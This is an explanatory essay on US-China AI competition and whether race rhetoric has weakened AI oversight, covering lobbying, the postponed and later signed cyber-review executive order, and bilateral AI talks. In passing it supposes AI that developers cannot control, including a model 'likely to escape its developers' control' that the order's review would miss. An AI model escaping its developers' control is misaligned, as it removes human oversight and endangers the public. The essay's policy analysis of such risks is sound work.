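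American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer. No like-for-like totals are available for the two countries, but the United States appears to be spending far more on building the largest models. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the defence contractor Scale AI, once told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, which is very hard to reconcile with these numbers.

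The spending gap is weaker evidence of what China wants than critics of the race framing tend to assume. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's budget would be much the same whether it wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware or simply didn't care about AGI.

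Choices that the shortage did not force are more informative. One is Beijing's ban on buying Nvidia chips in 2025, soon after Washington had reopened sales of the H20. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the rest would surely have taken every chip on offer. Beijing seems to have worried more about depending on American suppliers for the next decade than about falling behind in the next two years. (The United States doesn't pass this test very well either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.)

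Not everyone in China shares the American view that AGI will come from ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be "embodied", or able to act in the physical world. The five-year plan places embodied AI in the same tier as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. If Zhu and Yao are right, some of the money going into humanoid robots is funding AGI, and anyone who counts only data centres will miss it. Most of that money probably has more ordinary aims, such as replacing a shrinking workforce, but it still weakens the argument that China must have modest AGI ambitions because its computing clusters are small.

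### The followers are close

The best evidence for the strongest claim comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese developers had also made seven of the 28 leading language models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in March 2026, according to Caixin Global. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, although the American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released.

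Even in China, companies and the state have different aims, but the difference may be shrinking. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University noted in the DigiChina forum that the new plan gives leading companies more say in national decisions on technology and more freedom to choose technical approaches on state-funded projects. If DeepSeek's engineers persuade officials that AGI is near, Beijing could change course quickly because the people and models are already in place.

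A small gap shows that China could race, but not that it is trying to be first. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if Americans reach superintelligence. Wang sees this as a reason to doubt that the winner would keep a decisive advantage, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Following closely is also a sensible strategy for a country with fewer chips, because it can avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments.

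Military AI is a more immediate worry, and it doesn't depend on AGI. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan prioritises the armed forces' shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Dario Amodei argues that even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, and its industrial base could then help it take "a commanding lead on the global stage". Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to support export controls whether or not Xi Jinping is interested in superintelligence. The argument is about an arms competition between two hostile states, so it could hold even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is entirely right that the race Washington describes is a fiction.

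### What secrecy could hide

Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. As a contrary sign, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that superintelligence had begun to come up in Chinese discussions of AI and that some Americans had noticed. Such talk is weak evidence of China's aims, but so was the earlier absence of talk, on which critics had partly relied.

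If China started a secret AGI programme, its leaders could keep the decision to themselves and a few hundred researchers could stop publishing. Huge data centres and their power supply would be much harder to hide, at least as long as developing AGI requires them. Rendall and colleagues see nothing so far like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but there are hints of more caution. Amadori and colleagues mention reports that Chinese authorities warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States, for fear that Americans would press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips.

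However, Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, with official encouragement. A government that believed AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let American competitors download its laboratories' work. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies free to become more closed. If several did so at once while the state directed scarce chips to them, the case that China is racing to AGI would be much stronger.

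For now, the most likely reading is that Beijing wants to lead in AI, cares most about putting it to use, and is keeping the option of AGI open at modest cost. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be very sure of this, and a policy change might take a while to show.

### Beijing criticises the metaphor

In September 2026 Chinese state media attacked the race framing in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, quoted scholars who faulted Washington for its "winner-takes-all" approach and argued that a winner would face the same safety risks as everyone else. On the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

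Two weeks later, after Xi and Trump had met in Washington, the state magazine *Beijing Review* published a more thoughtful essay by Edemilson Paraná, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and that neither country will give up competing, but objects to picturing it as a race between self-contained national teams, because modern AI depends on researchers, chips and open-source software that cross borders. Paraná also describes a cycle in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs stronger restrictions.

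Beijing has an obvious interest in criticising the race, because American officials use it to justify export controls that hold China back. Xin Qiang of Fudan University came close to saying so in Chen's article, where he insisted that AI governance must not "lock in existing technological advantages" or constrain other countries' development. A country that is behind naturally prefers rules that stop the leader from using its lead. The criticism also helps China present itself to poorer countries as the power that shares its technology.

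So the articles are almost worthless as evidence of Chinese intentions, since a government that was secretly racing would also have every reason to publish them. But appearing in the *Global Times* makes their arguments neither better nor worse, and many of them closely resemble those that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made at Cambridge in 2018.

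## Has race talk weakened AI oversight in practice?

People have cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. It is harder to show that this argument changed a decision, because politicians usually have several reasons for what they do and tend to announce the one that sounds best. It is harder still to show that AI became less safe as a result. A bill that failed might have achieved little if passed, and companies might have taken the precautions it required anyway.

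Race talk may also accompany policies without being the main reason for them. One speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* denied that the race motivates most American policy and thought Americans rely on the idea too much "because it's simple". But the speaker accepted that some people in both countries sincerely see a race and act on it.

### How companies use the China argument

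*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of Transformer's article comes from this work, with examples from newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Because it is a collection of episodes, it shows how common the argument is but not how often lawmakers ignored it.

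One of the earliest episodes was in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Zuckerberg was therefore using the argument against privacy rules years before most politicians had heard of a race to AGI.

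Race talk was still in use when the Senate turned to AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. According to Leach, participants portrayed the kinds of regulation they disliked as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

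In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The China argument may have helped create the opposition Newsom faced, but the website doesn't show that it did.

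OpenAI went furthest in its 2025 comments to the White House on the AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. It used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. None of these three requests would directly weaken safety testing. Because OpenAI used the rivalry to justify everything it asked for, its argument is also poor evidence that any particular request would help against China.

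Officials have sometimes used the race argument to justify a decision already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, keeping an earlier promise to undo Biden's rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. But David Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

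Technology companies and investors have funded groups that promote the race framing. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China in 2025, and its chief executive attacked "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws". Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

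The record is mixed. Anthropic has cited China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia has argued that America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. These positions conflict, and both companies have something to gain or lose. Believing in a race is evidently compatible with wanting oversight. Biden's officials feared losing a race to AGI more than Trump's do, yet Biden required companies to share safety test results with the government.

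Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist, and another of the paper's four co-authors edits Transformer. These ties might incline the publication towards stricter AI regulation. But the foundation has also funded people on the other side of the argument about the race, including two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's efforts to contain China, and it has close links with Anthropic. Transformer disclosed most of this itself, and the companies' statements are public in any case.

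### Does deregulation buy security?

Behind much of this lobbying is a claim that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country should give up safety rules, on this view, because every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that the rules could achieve. Instead of arguing about whether "race" is a good metaphor, Abiri asks whether the sacrifice would pay off even for someone who cares only about security. It pays off only if three things are true:

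- Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
- Regulation slows innovation enough to matter.
- A faster but less regulated country is safer overall.

Against the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, it makes little sense to give up safety rules permanently for a brief advantage. This is persuasive if AI is an ordinary technology in which countries want to stay ahead. Someone who expects a race to AGI could conclude the opposite, that a small gap makes every month more valuable. Abiri's argument therefore doesn't settle the question for people who believe the race has a finish line, who are also the most tempted to give up safety rules.

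The second condition is an empirical question, and most research on it concerns environmental rules. Abiri cites a review that found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and argues that emissions standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. AI companies may benefit in the same way from clear rules on liability. But a rule that makes a developer wait before releasing a model deliberately slows that developer down.

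Abiri's argument is strongest on the third condition. Deregulation can weaken a country's own defences, first against cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation and later against biological weapons. In the long run, developers might hurry to deploy AGI that nobody can control. A rival gains from some of these weaknesses without building anything. In spring 2026, the cyber risk became concrete enough to divide the Trump administration.

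### The order that Trump postponed

Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos, that was so good at finding software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting in April to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order.

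The draft appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Most of it told the government to strengthen its own computer systems. It also set up a voluntary process for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". These partners, chosen jointly, could use the model to protect things like banks and power networks. The draft stated that nothing in this section authorised mandatory licensing.

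The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff. According to press reports collected in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Sacks warned that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. *The Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump too. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the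 decision.

This is better evidence than the earlier cases, because the person who made the decision cited the lead over China as the reason within hours. Other explanations are still possible. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico reported that some of the chief executives couldn't attend and would have sent deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs. The industry was also divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of the voluntary system, although OpenAI had heavily emphasized the rivalry with China a year earlier.

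Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after postponing it. The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost the same as the draft:

| | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | up to 90 days | up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the government's standards institute | directly with its director | through the Secretary of Commerce |
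| Who decides which models count | director of the NSA | director of the NSA |
| Participation by developers | voluntary | voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | not authorised | not authorised |

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the proposal with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump agreed once he felt that the industry would accept a 30-day window. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war".

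So the China argument probably contributed to the postponement, but it explains the shorter window less well. Companies had already pushed for 14 days because they found 90 too burdensome, and they would have complained even if China had no AI industry. If Trump had considered every week of the lead precious, he would have found 30 days hard to accept too.

It is hard to say whether the change made anyone less safe. It gave the government up to 60 fewer days to find dangerous flaws in a new model, but only when the developer would have volunteered that much time. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a 90-day wait is "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They also doubted that the government's testing centre had enough staff to review every model in the queue, since developers had released six within one recent three-month period. A well-prepared team could easily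 achieve more in a short review than an unprepared team could in a longer one.

They were more worried about how Trump had made the decision. Without an order, officials would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They thought a government with no settled process would probably overreact to a serious attack, so people who opposed the order for fear of heavy regulation were making it more likely.

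Critics disagreed about whether the signed version of the executive order did too little or too much. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use it to control AI more broadly.

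### Rivalry as a reason for oversight

Supporters of the order also used race language. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, praised it for "cementing America's continued global dominance in AI and cybersecurity", and Anthropic called it an important step in strengthening American leadership. Two weeks earlier, Vance had told reporters that Trump wanted to win the AI race "against all other countries in the world" and also to protect people.

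Rivalry can be a reason for caution. If a model can break into banks and power stations, a government that fears China will want to find the vulnerabilities before China does. Countries may therefore compete to be secure as well as to be first, and a politician who would never sign a "safety" law may sign one about cybersecurity.

But oversight justified by rivalry tends to cover only the dangers that a rival could exploit. Under the June order, the NSA judges models by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that was likely to escape its developers' control but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify for review. Rivalry also gives no obvious reason to act on harms such as discrimination, which do not make the country easier to attack.

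States have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. The law firm Pillsbury noted that California and New York were among the states that had passed laws regulating frontier models. California passed its law after the defeat of SB 1047, so the warning about China did not prevent frontier regulation in the state where most of the companies are. In Congress in 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

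The federal campaign against state laws continues, however. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the administration called overly burdensome state regulation, citing national and economic security. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties have drafted a federal framework that would temporarily override some state laws. Trump's supporters are divided. Days before the cancelled signing, his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

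### Talking to the rival

Critics of the race framing also expected it to block cooperation between governments. Trump met Xi in May 2026, a week before postponing the order. AI came up only briefly in public comments, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress. The domestic dispute delayed diplomacy slightly. According to WIRED, Bessent could not begin exploring a shared framework with China until the administration had settled its own policy.

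The two leaders achieved more in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the usual name, and said China had agreed to the new term. The Chinese State Council's statement describes the same two agreements but calls the technology "AI" throughout.

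Neither agreement limits what a company may build or requires anyone to test it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Governments that consider each other dangerous have good reasons to want a channel for emergencies, so the agreement shows only that rivalry allows some cooperation.

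In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps said the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also praised AI as a means of global competition, she said, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Earlier that month, Trump had played down the need to slow development.

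Talking about a race has not kept some American companies from slowing down. Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's AI development in September and wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei also slowed down but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Still, ABC News reported that executives cite Chinese competition as a key reason for their urgency.

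American race talk may undercut people in China who argue for caution, a harm that is hard to see. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its "Winning the Race" plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand by critics of the race framing, but it describes one way American rhetoric could affect Chinese policy even if no Chinese leader decided to race.
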